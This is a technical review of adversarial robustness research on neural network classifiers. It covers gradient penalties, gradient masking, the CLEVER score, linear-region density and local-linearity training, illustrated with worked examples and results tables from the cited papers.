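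Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, had already reported that a gradient penalty could compete with adversarial training on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues dispute that any earlier work achieved this and attribute their own success mainly to smooth activation functions. To test this explanation, they replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape.

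| Training | Activation | No attack | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial | GeLU | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.6% | 33.4% |

In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps at region boundaries, so gradient descent has trouble minimising a penalty on it. The ReLU network reached only 17 percent accuracy on clean images, probably because training at this penalty strength failed. If the penalty had instead flattened the region around each image and left the neighbouring regions steep, accuracy on clean images would have been good.

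Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured how nearly linear the loss was. They chose two random points in the permitted ball and a third on the line between them, then squared the difference between the loss at the third point and the value that a straight line would give. The average was 0.0036 for the ordinary network, 0.000019 with the gradient penalty and 0.0000082 with adversarial training. Because these are squared differences, the typical difference in loss was about 14 times smaller with the gradient penalty than for the ordinary network, and about 21 times smaller with adversarial training.

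A flatter loss could explain this improvement, since the l2 norm of the gradient fell even more, from 28.7 to 0.31 in both robust networks. The ratio of curvature to gradient norm is stronger evidence that the loss became straighter, as it fell from about 10,000 to about 2 in both. The values behind all these averages vary greatly between images, so only the orders of magnitude are reliable.

At the original images, the two robust networks had nearly the same gradient norm and curvature, yet their robust accuracy differed by 4.5 points. Both networks became steeper with distance from the image along the direction of an attack, but the one trained with the gradient penalty did so faster.

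The direction of the gradient may also matter. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin-B so that the gradients of its class scores lined up with the edges in the image, without penalising their size. The model reached 35.0 percent under the same attack. They take this as evidence that image-like gradients cause robustness, though the training may also have made the gradients smaller.

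Robust accuracy on these benchmarks remains far below ordinary accuracy. The best ImageNet result in the 2024 study was 59.6 percent, from the adversarially trained Swin-L, and the best of the 19 CIFAR-10 models that Ngnawé and colleagues tested reached 67.7 percent at 8/255. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such models, has since added newer entries. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares a 2025 entry with the gradient-penalty model and several others. It finds that robust accuracy is higher when the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class has a lower dimension, which the gradient at a single image doesn't measure.

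### Small gradients without robustness

Gradient masking is a state in which gradients are small or misleading although nearby adversarial perturbations exist. The simplest way to produce it is to multiply a network's scores, or logits, by a large constant c. With two classes, the standard training loss is

L = ln(1 + e^(−cm)),

and the norm of its gradient is c‖∇m‖/(1 + e^(cm)). Suppose the margin m is 1 before scaling and its gradient has a norm of 10, so the first-order distance estimate is 0.1. The table also gives the loss gradient for a misclassified input with m = −1 and the same ‖∇m‖.

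| c | Loss gradient, correct input | Loss gradient, misclassified input | Distance estimate, correct input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | about 10^−430 | 10,000 | 0.1 |

A computer rounds 10^−430 to zero, so an attack that follows the loss gradient leaves the input unchanged. The decision boundary, where m = 0, is still in the same place, and an attacker can avoid this problem by following the gradient of the margin instead.

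Confident networks can have this problem without anyone intending it. In the ordinary ResNet-50 that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested, 10-step PGD failed on about 25 of the 10,000 images, but AutoAttack succeeded on all of them. The average loss gradient was 0.03 on the images where PGD failed and 3,021 on the rest.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that masking can also be a matter of degree and proposes metrics for it. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes a partial case, comparing small CIFAR-10 classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with conventionally trained ones. Without adversarial training, the reinforcement-learning classifiers looked much more robust under l2 PGD. Under l∞ PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, the difference never exceeded 4 percentage points. The paper concludes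 that reinforcement learning had mainly disrupted the information in the gradient.

### The CLEVER score

The first-order estimate uses the gradient at one point. CLEVER, short for Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, uses the steepest gradient in a neighbourhood. By the mean value theorem, a perturbation δ changes the margin by ∇m(x + sδ)·δ for some s between 0 and 1. If the gradient's dual norm never exceeds K within a distance R of x, no perturbation smaller than

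min(m(x)/K, R)

can change the prediction. For score (a) at x = 0.5 with R = 1, the steepest slope is 4, so the bound is 1.5/4 = 0.375, half the true distance.

Finding K exactly is infeasible for large networks, so CLEVER computes the gradient at many random points in the ball and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. His counterexample rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels before passing the image to a fragile network. The combined function is a staircase, so its gradient is zero at almost every point. All the samples will be zero, and CLEVER will rate the network as extremely robust. (The first-order estimate fails in the same way. *Measuring Generalization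 with Optimal Transport* (2021), which uses the same ratio of margin to gradient norm, includes a constant of 10^−6 to keep it finite.)

CLEVER's theory requires a function without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump in the staircase with a steep, narrow ramp. Making the ramps narrower makes it arbitrarily unlikely that any sample lands on one. He added that rounding on a computer can cause similar failures and that CLEVER gives no warning when they occur.

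Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids the vanishing loss gradient, and that its random samples are likely to escape a small masked area around the image. For staircases, they proposed computing the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. This requires knowing the network's design, but they intend CLEVER for designers who have that knowledge.

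They tested the proposal on 100 ImageNet images and a 121-layer network, with and without a step that reduced the colour depth to three bits. With the second-most-likely class as the target, the average score was 0.142 without the step and 0.102 with it, so masking no longer inflated the score. On the original network, the CW attack, which searches for small successful perturbations, found perturbations with an average distance of 0.206.

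The reply deals with masking that the user knows about, a case in which Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates. It doesn't answer his objection that a user can't tell whether a high score reflects robustness or an unnoticed failure, and random samples could still miss a narrow steep area. CLEVER may also rank models differently from an attack. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) proposes two measures for ranking CIFAR-10 models and reports that one matched CLEVER's order and the other matched the CW attack's, which suggests that those two orders differed.

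### What to check besides the gradient

A small gradient is evidence of robustness if it is small relative to the margin and stays small wherever the attacker can move the input. Dividing the margin by the norm of its own gradient accounts for the first condition. Checking the second requires measuring the gradient at points other than the original input.

Finlay and Oberman therefore bound the distance for individual images using both the loss gradient and a limit on the error of the linear approximation. In practice, they treat the resulting values as heuristic.

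Attacks provide another test, especially attacks that would still work if the gradients were misleading. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made several such checks on their gradient-penalty model:

- AutoAttack's gradient-free component made 5,000 queries per image, and the model still had 51.6 percent accuracy under the full set of attacks.
- Doubling the number of steps in the other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points.
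- Perturbations made for the adversarially trained model were less effective than perturbations made with the model's own gradients, leaving 63.6 percent accuracy instead of 54 percent. With masked gradients, one would expect the opposite.
- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the permitted perturbation grew. If it had levelled off, the attacks would have been failing for some reason other than robustness.

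Given these results, masking is unlikely to explain most of the model's robustness, although failed attacks cannot prove that an image has no adversarial perturbation.

Thorough attacks take a lot of computation. For the 42 encoders of Huang and colleagues, going from 10 to 200 steps increased the computing time from about 2 to 41 GPU-hours. Drift can help researchers choose which encoders to attack for longer. Seventeen of the encoders lost at least 20 points under the longer attack, and the 11 with the largest drift after 10 steps were all among them. When 11 encoders were chosen by their accuracy after 10 steps instead, only five were among the 17.

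## Are networks with fewer linear regions near the data more robust?

Within a single training run, networks often become more robust as linear regions move away from their data. But region density is a poor guide for comparing networks in general, because a function with one linear region can be less robust than a function with a thousand. Density and robustness probably change together because smaller gradients inside the network affect both.

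### Counting boundaries around an image

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked region density throughout training. To estimate the density around an input, they chose P random perpendicular directions and placed two points on each, at distance r on either side of the input. They passed all 2P points through the network and counted the units, across all layers, whose weighted sum was positive at some of the points and negative at others. This count was their estimate. Most of their experiments used P = 25 and r = 0.005.

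In the first layer, the count is exact for the solid shape whose corners are the 2P points, because a linear function that changes sign inside the shape must have different signs at two corners. In later layers the count is approximate, because earlier units have bent the shape. At 20 stages in training an MNIST network, Humayun and colleagues checked the estimate against SplineCam, an algorithm that computes the exact regions on a two-dimensional slice. Both measures rose and fell at similar times.

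The neighbourhood is much smaller than the distance an attack can move an image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 moves it an l2 distance of 1.66, which is more than 300 times r if both use the same pixel scale. A low count in the neighbourhood therefore does not mean that the whole attack stays inside one region.

### Regions move towards the decision boundary

Humayun and colleagues trained their networks without adversarial examples. One was a four-layer ReLU network, 200 units wide, trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. The number of linear regions around these images fell at first, then rose until the network fitted its training data. After about 10,000 steps it began to fall again, and accuracy under PGD attack began to rise at about the same time, long after ordinary test accuracy had levelled off. Humayun and colleagues call this late improvement "delayed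 robustness", by analogy with grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after a network has fitted its training data.

They report the same pattern for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), and for a small GPT that they trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text. They attacked the image networks using l∞ PGD with limits from 0.03 to 0.20 and a step size of 0.0156, taking 100 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other image datasets. For the GPT, they used PGD to change the vectors that represent the characters by up to 0.03.

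The count also fell around random points in the input space during the last phase, so Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to find where the boundaries had moved. In an MNIST network with enlarged initial weights, two square slices near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions late in training. Two slices of the same size farther away contained 32,018 and 33,273. Humayun and colleagues call this movement "region migration" and argue that it produces the robustness by leaving large linear regions around the data.

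Larger batches, deeper or wider networks and more training data made the change happen sooner, while random labels delayed it. With batch normalization, the robustness either did not appear or came much later, and the counts were higher. Humayun and colleagues explain this with a theorem that batch normalization places each layer's boundaries as close to the training data as possible. This fits Zhang and Wu's finding that batch normalization produces narrow regions. Batch normalization is standard in image classifiers, so "always" in the paper's title is too strong.

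### Is the late robustness real?

Humayun and colleagues report that after 200,000 steps, the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 was almost as accurate under PGD as on clean images. That would be remarkable for an ordinary network, since the best adversarially robust CIFAR-10 model that Ngnawé and colleagues tested reached only 67.7 percent accuracy at 8/255 (about 0.03).

Gradient masking could explain some of it, because long training tends to make a network extremely confident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) documents this failure in classifiers trained on voting data. A small convolutional network and a ResNet-20 often gave one class a confidence of exactly 1, which made the attack's gradients zero. Using a different loss function solved the problem. The step size is another weakness in the PGD tests. Ten steps of 0.0156 add up to 0.156, so an attack that starts at the image cannot reach a limit of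 0.16 or 0.20.

Humayun and colleagues also ran AutoAttack and report that accuracy under it rose late in training. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, that robustness under AutoAttack increased as the boundary count fell. They tested a fully connected network on MNIST (perturbation limit 0.03), a GPT on Shakespeare (0.01), and Pythia 160M, a small language model (0.001). The language-model attacks changed the vectors that represent the text.

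These results make it unlikely that masking explains the whole effect. But the perturbations were small, and the limit of 0.03 on MNIST is about an eighth of the one Goodfellow and colleagues used. The late gains in robustness seem real, but PGD is not enough to support the claim that robust accuracy nearly equals ordinary accuracy.

### Defining local complexity

In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar try to explain the late drop in region density. They consider fully connected ReLU networks with one output, and data from a bounded part of the input space.

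With fixed weights, a small enough ball around almost any input contains no boundary at all, so a density at a single point would be zero nearly everywhere. Patel and Montúfar avoid this by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which shifts the boundaries slightly. They then define the density at x as

f(x) = lim (ε → 0) E[size of the boundaries within ε of x] / (volume of the ball of radius ε).

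The "size" is a number of points when the network has one input, a length when it has two, and an (n − 1)-dimensional volume when it has n. Local complexity (LC) is the average of f(x) over the data distribution.

Their formula for computing it is

LC ≈ Σᵢ E[‖∇zᵢ(x)‖₂ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) · aᵢ(x)],

where the sum runs over all hidden units. Here zᵢ is the unit's weighted sum before the bias, ρᵢ is the probability density of the level at which the unit switches, and aᵢ is 1 if a chain of active units connects the unit to the output and 0 otherwise. A unit contributes most when it is close to switching and its weighted sum changes quickly with the input.

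A network with a single hidden unit, v·ReLU(2x − 1), has a kink at x = 0.5. If σ = 0.1, the density is 2 × 3.99 = 7.98 kinks per unit of length at x = 0.5 and about 1.08 at x = 0.6. For data spread evenly between 0 and 1, the local complexity is 1, as expected for one kink on an interval of length 1.

The local complexity does not depend on the output weight v. It is 1 whether v is 0.01 or 1,000, although the slope to the right of the kink is 0.02 in the first case and 2,000 in the second.

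### Low-dimensional features

Patel and Montúfar connect local complexity to the features that a network learns. They define the local rank of a layer, LRₗ, as the average number of independent directions in which the layer's weighted sums can change when the input moves slightly. They prove that

LC ≤ n₀ · C_bias · C_grad · (√LR₁ + … + √LR_L),

where n₀ is the number of inputs, C_bias = 1/(σ√(2π)), and C_grad is an upper bound on the gradient norm of every unit. If a layer's rank falls from 100 to 4, its term in the sum falls from 10 to 2. Networks that compress their inputs into a few features therefore have a lower ceiling on local complexity. A second bound, in the opposite direction, limits the number of directions with a substantial effect in terms of local complexity.

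In an experiment with Gaussian data, 100 inputs and layers of 200 units, local complexity and local rank fell together late in training. The correlation between them was 0.85, 0.96 and 0.99 in the second, third and fourth layers. On MNIST, local rank dropped at about the time robustness rose, but it changed in a more complicated way over the whole run.

### From local complexity to the average gradient

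Patel and Montúfar prove the link to robustness in four steps, using what they call total variation (TV), the norm of the output's gradient averaged over the data and the bias noise.

1. By the chain rule, the output's gradient combines the gradients of the units in layer l with the gradient of the rest of the network.
2. Its norm is therefore at most Cₗ times the sum of the norms of those units' gradients, where Cₗ is the Lipschitz constant of the rest of the network.
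3. Adding this inequality over all L layers gives L · TV ≤ max Cₗ · Σᵢ E‖∇zᵢ‖₂.
4. The formula for local complexity contains the same gradient norms, so LC limits their sum, apart from units that are far from switching or cannot affect the output.

The result is

TV ≤ (max Cₗ / (L·c_η)) · (LC + correction terms).

A unit counts in the proof only if it is within η of switching, and c_η is the lowest value of the bias density within that distance. A small η puts many units into the correction terms, but a large η makes c_η tiny and the bound loose. At η = 4σ, for example, c_η is about 1/3,000 of the density's peak.

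Under this bound, a low local complexity limits the average gradient when the correction terms and Lipschitz constants are also small, but a high local complexity does not imply a large gradient. Requiring small Lipschitz constants is a serious condition because they measure steepness themselves. In the one-unit network, v enters the bound through these constants.

### From the average gradient to an attack

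An average over the data obscures the inputs that an attacker looks for. If every margin is 1 and the gradient norm is 0.01 at 99 percent of inputs and 100 at the rest, the average norm is about 1. However, the first-order distance estimate is 100 for most inputs and 0.01 for the others. Even at an input with a small gradient, the score may become steep a short distance away. Total variation also does not include the margin, so like any gradient norm it depends on the scale of the scores.

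Patel and Montúfar prove a direct robustness result only for networks with one input. If the margin at a point is above γ, and the data density is at least c everywhere within ε of it, then TV ≤ cγ rules out adversarial examples in that interval. An adversarial example would require the score to fall by more than γ within the interval, and because TV weights the slopes there by at least c, it would then exceed cγ. This argument does not extend to images, where an attacker can follow a steep path so narrow that it hardly affects the average. The theorem also requires the whole interval to lie within the range of the data, but an adversarial perturbation may take an image outside it.

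For higher dimensions, they argue that small gradients make it harder for PGD to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking has the same effect, so PGD's difficulty in finding adversarial examples is not evidence that none exist.

Patel and Montúfar's own experiments weaken the proposed link. With initial weights at twice the usual scale, an MNIST network's local complexity and total variation both fell late in training while its accuracy under attack rose. At the usual scale, local complexity still fell and robustness rose, but total variation sometimes increased. They attribute the increase to larger Lipschitz constants, which is consistent with the theorem, but a lower average gradient cannot explain the robustness in the runs where total variation rose. If the robustness was real, the margins probably grew faster than the gradients.

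### Why training should lower local complexity

A network's gradients are products of its weight matrices, so limiting the size of the weights also limits local complexity. Patel and Montúfar bound local complexity by a constant times the representation cost to the power L, where L is the number of layers. The representation cost is the smallest total weight norm with which a network can compute a given function. The published constant looks unreliable, because the number of inputs is on the opposite side from where an earlier step of the proof puts it, but this doesn't affect the argument, which depends on the power.

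Patel and Montúfar combine this bound with a theory of grokking in which training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, has two stages. They prove that in a network with one hidden layer, local complexity barely changes during the first stage, when the weights barely move. In the second stage, training approaches the smallest weights that classify every training example with a margin of at least 1. If the weight norm grows at the rate the theory predicts, local complexity is at most proportional to ln(1/λ), where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 would only double this limit.

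Several of the assumptions are doubtful for real networks. The theory of the two stages requires smooth networks, which ReLU networks are not, and one of the bounds applies only if training finds the global optimum. Patel and Montúfar present the connection as a heuristic.

The experimental results also conflict. Patel and Montúfar found that stronger weight decay made local complexity drop earlier and further on MNIST. Humayun and colleagues found that increasing weight decay from 0 to 1 delayed robustness on MNIST, and that its effect on region migration in a CIFAR-10 network depended on the amount of weight decay. They also observed migration with no weight decay, so it doesn't require an explicit penalty on the weights.

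### One steep region and a thousand flat ones

Two functions of one input show why density cannot determine robustness by itself. On the interval from 0 to 1, let the margin of a linear classifier be

m(x) = 100x − 49.

A linear classifier with slope 100 has one linear region and no boundaries between regions, so its local complexity is zero. It is still fragile, because at x = 0.5 the margin is 1 and a change of 0.01 in the input reaches the decision boundary. The theorem on total variation still holds if ReLU units compute this function, because units that never switch near the data go into the correction terms.

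Now suppose the margin zigzags between 1 and 1.0001 on the same interval, in 1,000 linear pieces that are each 0.001 long, with slopes alternating between 0.1 and −0.1. It falls to zero only at x = 2. Despite the 1,000 linear regions, no change smaller than 1 to an input in the interval can cause an error.

Trained networks need not resemble either function, so density and robustness may still be associated, but the evidence from comparing networks is mixed. Sotoudeh and Thakur found fewer linear pieces in most robustly trained networks than in ordinary ones, but slightly more in PGD-trained MNIST networks. Gamba and colleagues also showed that density is a poor measure of nonlinearity.

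### Number or distribution?

An earlier paper, *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks* (Daroczy, 2020), started from Hanin and Rolnick's finding that training hardly changes the number of linear regions. It proposed that learning instead changes how the regions are distributed, and that this might be related to adversarial robustness.

Daroczy's measure, tangent sensitivity, describes how much the gradient of the output with respect to the weights changes when the input changes slightly. It is the same at every point in an activation region. Its average over the input space therefore depends on the volume of each region, so a few large regions can matter more than thousands of small ones. Computing these volumes exactly is infeasible, and Daroczy used simpler bounds. His experiments on CIFAR-10 compared these bounds with the gap between training and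 test accuracy, so they did not test the link to adversarial robustness.

Region migration is the kind of change he had in mind, because the density of regions falls near the data as they gather at the decision boundary. But his hypothesis needs a further condition, since robustness in the two examples above depends on how steep the score is and how large the margin is, wherever the regions lie.

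### Cause, by-product or shared cause

The strongest case that robustness and having fewer regions near the data share a cause comes from the formula for local complexity, which sums the units' gradient norms, weighting each by how close the unit is to switching. If the hidden units' gradients shrink, fewer boundaries lie near the data, and the output's gradient tends to shrink too. The network then becomes more robust if the margins do not shrink in proportion.

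Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *GrokAlign*, explain delayed robustness in terms of gradients. In a ReLU network without biases, the margin equals the dot product of its gradient and the input, so the first-order l2 distance estimate is

m(x)/‖∇m(x)‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the input. The estimate is largest when the two point in the same direction. Walker and colleagues prove that a network which minimises its loss under a limit on the Jacobian's size reaches this alignment at the training points, provided the linear formula there has no constant term. Among Jacobians of rank one, the aligned ones give the greatest l2 robustness within the linear region. The number of regions does not enter either proof, and Walker and colleagues treat region migration as a geometric change linked to alignment.

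They also penalised the size of the Jacobian during training and report that this caused grokking much sooner than weight decay did. One of their robustness tests used a network with 40,000 inputs, only two of which determined the class, and added random noise to the others. Because the noise was random, this test is weaker evidence about attacks than one with adversarial perturbations would be.

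Fahradyan and colleagues argue for a causal chain through "massive activations", a handful of values in a hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A very large value can push a unit's weighted sum so far from zero that small changes to the input no longer switch the unit. They prove that this keeps an input away from all boundaries if the large value dominates every layer and its weight in every unit is large enough. To test the effect, they set the four to six largest values to zero in three trained models.

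| Model | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged under attack | Boundary count near the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny, an image transformer | 71.9% → 59.4% | 39.8% → 21.9% | 47.6 → 62.0 |
| GPT on Shakespeare | 63.5% → 26.0% | 59.4% → 2.0% | 11.7 → 43.1 |
| Pythia 160M | 41.2% → 21.1% | 6.6% → 1.0% | 2,483 → 3,256 |

Zeroing the same number of random values had little effect on any of the three measures, which is good evidence that massive activations influence both density and robustness. It does not show that they influence robustness through density, because zeroing the massive activations also seriously damaged the models, as the drop in accuracy shows, and probably reduced their margins. Many transformers also rescale each hidden vector to a standard size. Removing a value that dominates the vector would then enlarge all the others, which could both make the network steeper and bring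 more units close to switching.

Low density is therefore best understood as a sign of other changes that make a network robust, rather than the main cause. It may still contribute, because the linear formula gives an exact guarantee inside a large region. Isolating its own effect would require an experiment that changes the density while keeping margins and gradients fixed. Lee and colleagues did part of this by using a penalty that enlarges linear regions. On Caltech-256, the penalty hardly changed how often the perturbations they tested flipped the predicted class, although they had not chosen those perturbations to cause errors.

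## Does training a network to be locally linear make it robust?

Training for local linearity does not by itself make a network robust, because a linear function can be steep. It makes robustness easier to prove, and it can prevent a sudden failure that affects forms of adversarial training that use little compute. Several methods that train for linearity have produced robust networks, but most also shrink the gradient, so linearity alone does not explain their success.

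### Enlarging the linear region

Croce and colleagues train ReLU networks to keep two boundaries away from each training image: the edge of its activation region and the decision boundary. Write r(x) for the distance to the edge and d(x) for the first-order distance estimate, which is negative if the network misclassifies the image. They add to the training loss a multiple of

max(0, 1 − r(x)/R) + max(0, 1 − d(x)/D),

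where R and D are target distances. With both targets at 0.15, an image with r = 0.03 and d = 0.12 has a penalty of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The penalty disappears once both distances reach 0.15. In practice, Croce and colleagues average each term over several of the nearest boundaries, so that each update moves more of them.

For a correctly classified image, the smaller of r(x) and d(x) is a guaranteed safe radius, and this radius is exact when d(x) is the smaller. In ordinary networks, r(x) is so small that the guarantee is almost useless.

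The table gives results for small convolutional networks under l∞ perturbations of up to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Robust error is the share of images that the network misclassifies under the worst permitted perturbation. Attacks give a lower bound on this share, and verification methods give an upper bound.

| Training | MNIST error | MNIST robust error | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 robust error |
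|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9% | 74–100% | 24.6% | 91–100% |
| Adversarial | 0.8% | 3–100% | 27.0% | 52.5–88.5% |
| Region and distance penalty | 1.7% | 6.0% | 34.6% | 57.5–61.0% |
| Penalty and adversarial | 1.2% | 3.6% | 35.4% | 47.9–54.2% |

The penalty mainly increases how much robustness verification can prove. Attacks succeeded more often against the networks trained with the penalty alone than against the adversarially trained ones, but verification could not certify any images for the adversarially trained MNIST network.

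Larger regions help one verification method because it has to consider both states of every unit that might switch within the permitted ball. On an MNIST network with ordinary training, this method ran for almost 2,000 minutes and certified 1 percent of 1,000 images. When training included the penalty, the method took 35 to 79 minutes and certified at least 99.3 percent.

Croce and colleagues also tested the region term separately, by training fully connected networks on three datasets with and without it. In all six comparisons, the term increased the average distance they could prove safe, for example from 0.35 to 0.69 on one MNIST network. The average length of perturbation a strong attack needed rose in three comparisons, fell in two and stayed the same in one. Enlarging the region therefore seems to make robustness easier to prove without reliably increasing it. The evidence is not conclusive,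 because the paired networks differed slightly in accuracy and the attack does not always find the shortest perturbation. On one traffic-sign network, the attack's perturbations were at least 10 percent longer than necessary for 18.5 percent of the test images.

The method has not been shown to work at scale. On traffic signs, a network with one hidden layer met the condition for an exact distance on 99.97 percent of test images, compared with 1.12 percent after ordinary training. For convolutional networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, the share never exceeded 0.09 percent. The CIFAR-10 tests also used perturbations of only 2/255, rather than the usual 8/255.

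### Penalising the worst linearization error

A ball of radius 8/255 around an image usually contains many linear regions, so Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, do not try to fit it inside one. They instead penalise the largest linearization error of the loss L anywhere in the ball:

E(x) = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇L(x)·δ|, over all δ with l∞ norm at most ε.

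To see how this limits an attack, add the linear prediction to the change in the loss and subtract it again:

L(x + δ) − L(x) = ∇L(x)·δ + [L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇L(x)·δ].

The bracket is never larger than E(x) in absolute value, so

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |∇L(x)·δ| + E(x).

Both terms on the right must be small for the bound to be useful. If E(x) is zero but the gradient has an l1 norm of 100, a perturbation of 8/255 can still raise the loss by 3.1. If the gradient is zero but E(x) is 3.1, an attack may raise the loss by the same amount. This second case is gradient masking, where the gradient at x doesn't show that the loss can rise nearby.

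Qin and colleagues therefore minimise

L(x) + λE(x) + μ|∇L(x)·δ*|,

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest linearization error. They search for δ* with a few gradient steps, and they use smooth activation functions because the method assumes a smooth loss.

They also argue that penalising E(x) alone can be enough. For the standard classification loss, they prove that

|∇L(x)·δ| ≤ √((2/p)(E(x) + q)),

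where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class and q is the error of a particular quadratic approximation to the loss. The bound works because this loss is a curved function of the scores. Take the linear margin m(x) = 100x − 49 from the previous section, with the two-class loss ln(1 + e^(−m)). At x = 0.5 the margin is 1. Lowering x by 0.03 brings the margin to −2 and raises the loss by 1.81, while the gradient of the loss predicts a rise of only 0.81. The linearization error of the loss is therefore 1, although the margin is perfectly linear. A penalty on E(x) discourages steep margins as well as bends.

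In experiments, the gradient term still raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 49.4 to 51.1 percent on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where the permitted change was 4/255, it raised accuracy under attack from 41.3 to 47.0 percent.

The best CIFAR-10 network reached 52.8 percent accuracy at 8/255 against an attack that tried every wrong class as a target, compared with 49.8 percent for an adversarially trained network of the same design. On the first 1,000 ImageNet test images, the new method reached 47.0 percent, compared with 39.7 percent for adversarial training. It used two attack steps per update instead of 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. At 16/255, every ImageNet model that Qin and colleagues tested had less than 8 percent accuracy under attack. The new method's results were records in 2019, but the models that Ngnawé and colleagues and Rodríguez-Muñoz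 and colleagues tested in 2024 include more robust ones on both datasets.

A more linear loss also made accuracy under weak attacks a better predictor of accuracy under strong ones. When Qin and colleagues strengthened the attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 2.2 points for their more linear network and by 5.6 points for the adversarially trained network.

The search for δ* must not be too weak, however. When the search took a single step per update, the network trained with the penalty on E(x) had only 1.6 percent accuracy under attack. With two steps, accuracy was 44.5 percent, while adversarial training with one or two steps gave zero. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, reached 48.4 percent with two-step adversarial training on a smaller network, using a different step size and learning-rate schedule.

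### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) observed in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss. They wanted to know whether the lower curvature causes the network's robustness or merely accompanies it.

Their theorem replaces the loss with its second-order Taylor approximation. Suppose the loss must rise by c before the prediction changes, its gradient is g, and the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is ν > 0. The shortest l2 perturbation that changes the prediction then has length at least

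(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

This is the exact distance if the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the distance is 0.5 for ν = 4 and approaches 1 as the curvature goes to zero. But a loss with no curvature and ‖g‖ = 2 also gives a distance of 0.5, so lowering the curvature helps only if the gradient does not grow at the same time.

Their method, CURE, penalises

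‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂²,

where z is a unit vector along the sign of the gradient and h is the length of the step. Measuring curvature in every direction would take too much computation, and the gradient direction tends to be among the most curved.

Fine-tuning with this penalty for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from zero to 36.3 percent. Adversarial training gave 43.7 percent. A larger network reached 41.4 percent with the penalty and 45.8 percent with adversarial training. Increasing the PGD steps to 100 lowered the larger fine-tuned network's accuracy only to 41.1 percent, and a gradient-free attack was less effective than PGD.

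Qin and colleagues later tested a published CURE network and measured 37.6 percent accuracy under their strongest attack. Versions they retrained with smooth activations and a different learning-rate schedule reached about 45 percent. CURE therefore does make networks robust, although slightly less so than adversarial training.

### The sudden collapse of one-step training

Adversarial training with PGD takes a lot of computation because every update requires several gradient steps on the input. Training on FGSM examples requires only one, but it can fail abruptly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting.

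Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one such failure in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1 percent to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5 to 86.7 percent. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the loss gradient at a random point in the permitted ball around it. This fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so gradients that had been almost parallel became almost perpendicular.

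FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the ball if the gradient is constant there. When the loss is nonlinear, it may be low at the FGSM point and high elsewhere in the ball. For example, the loss might rise from 0.1 at the image to 3 halfway along the FGSM step, then fall back to 0.1 at the end. Training on the end point then does nothing to remove the peak, because the loss there is already low.

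An early remedy was to start FGSM from a random point in the ball. Its inventors thought this helped by making the perturbations more varied, since plain FGSM always moves every pixel by the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD perturbations that also moved every pixel by the full ε. The resulting network had 50.6 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5 percent for ordinary PGD training, so a lack of variety was not the problem with plain FGSM.

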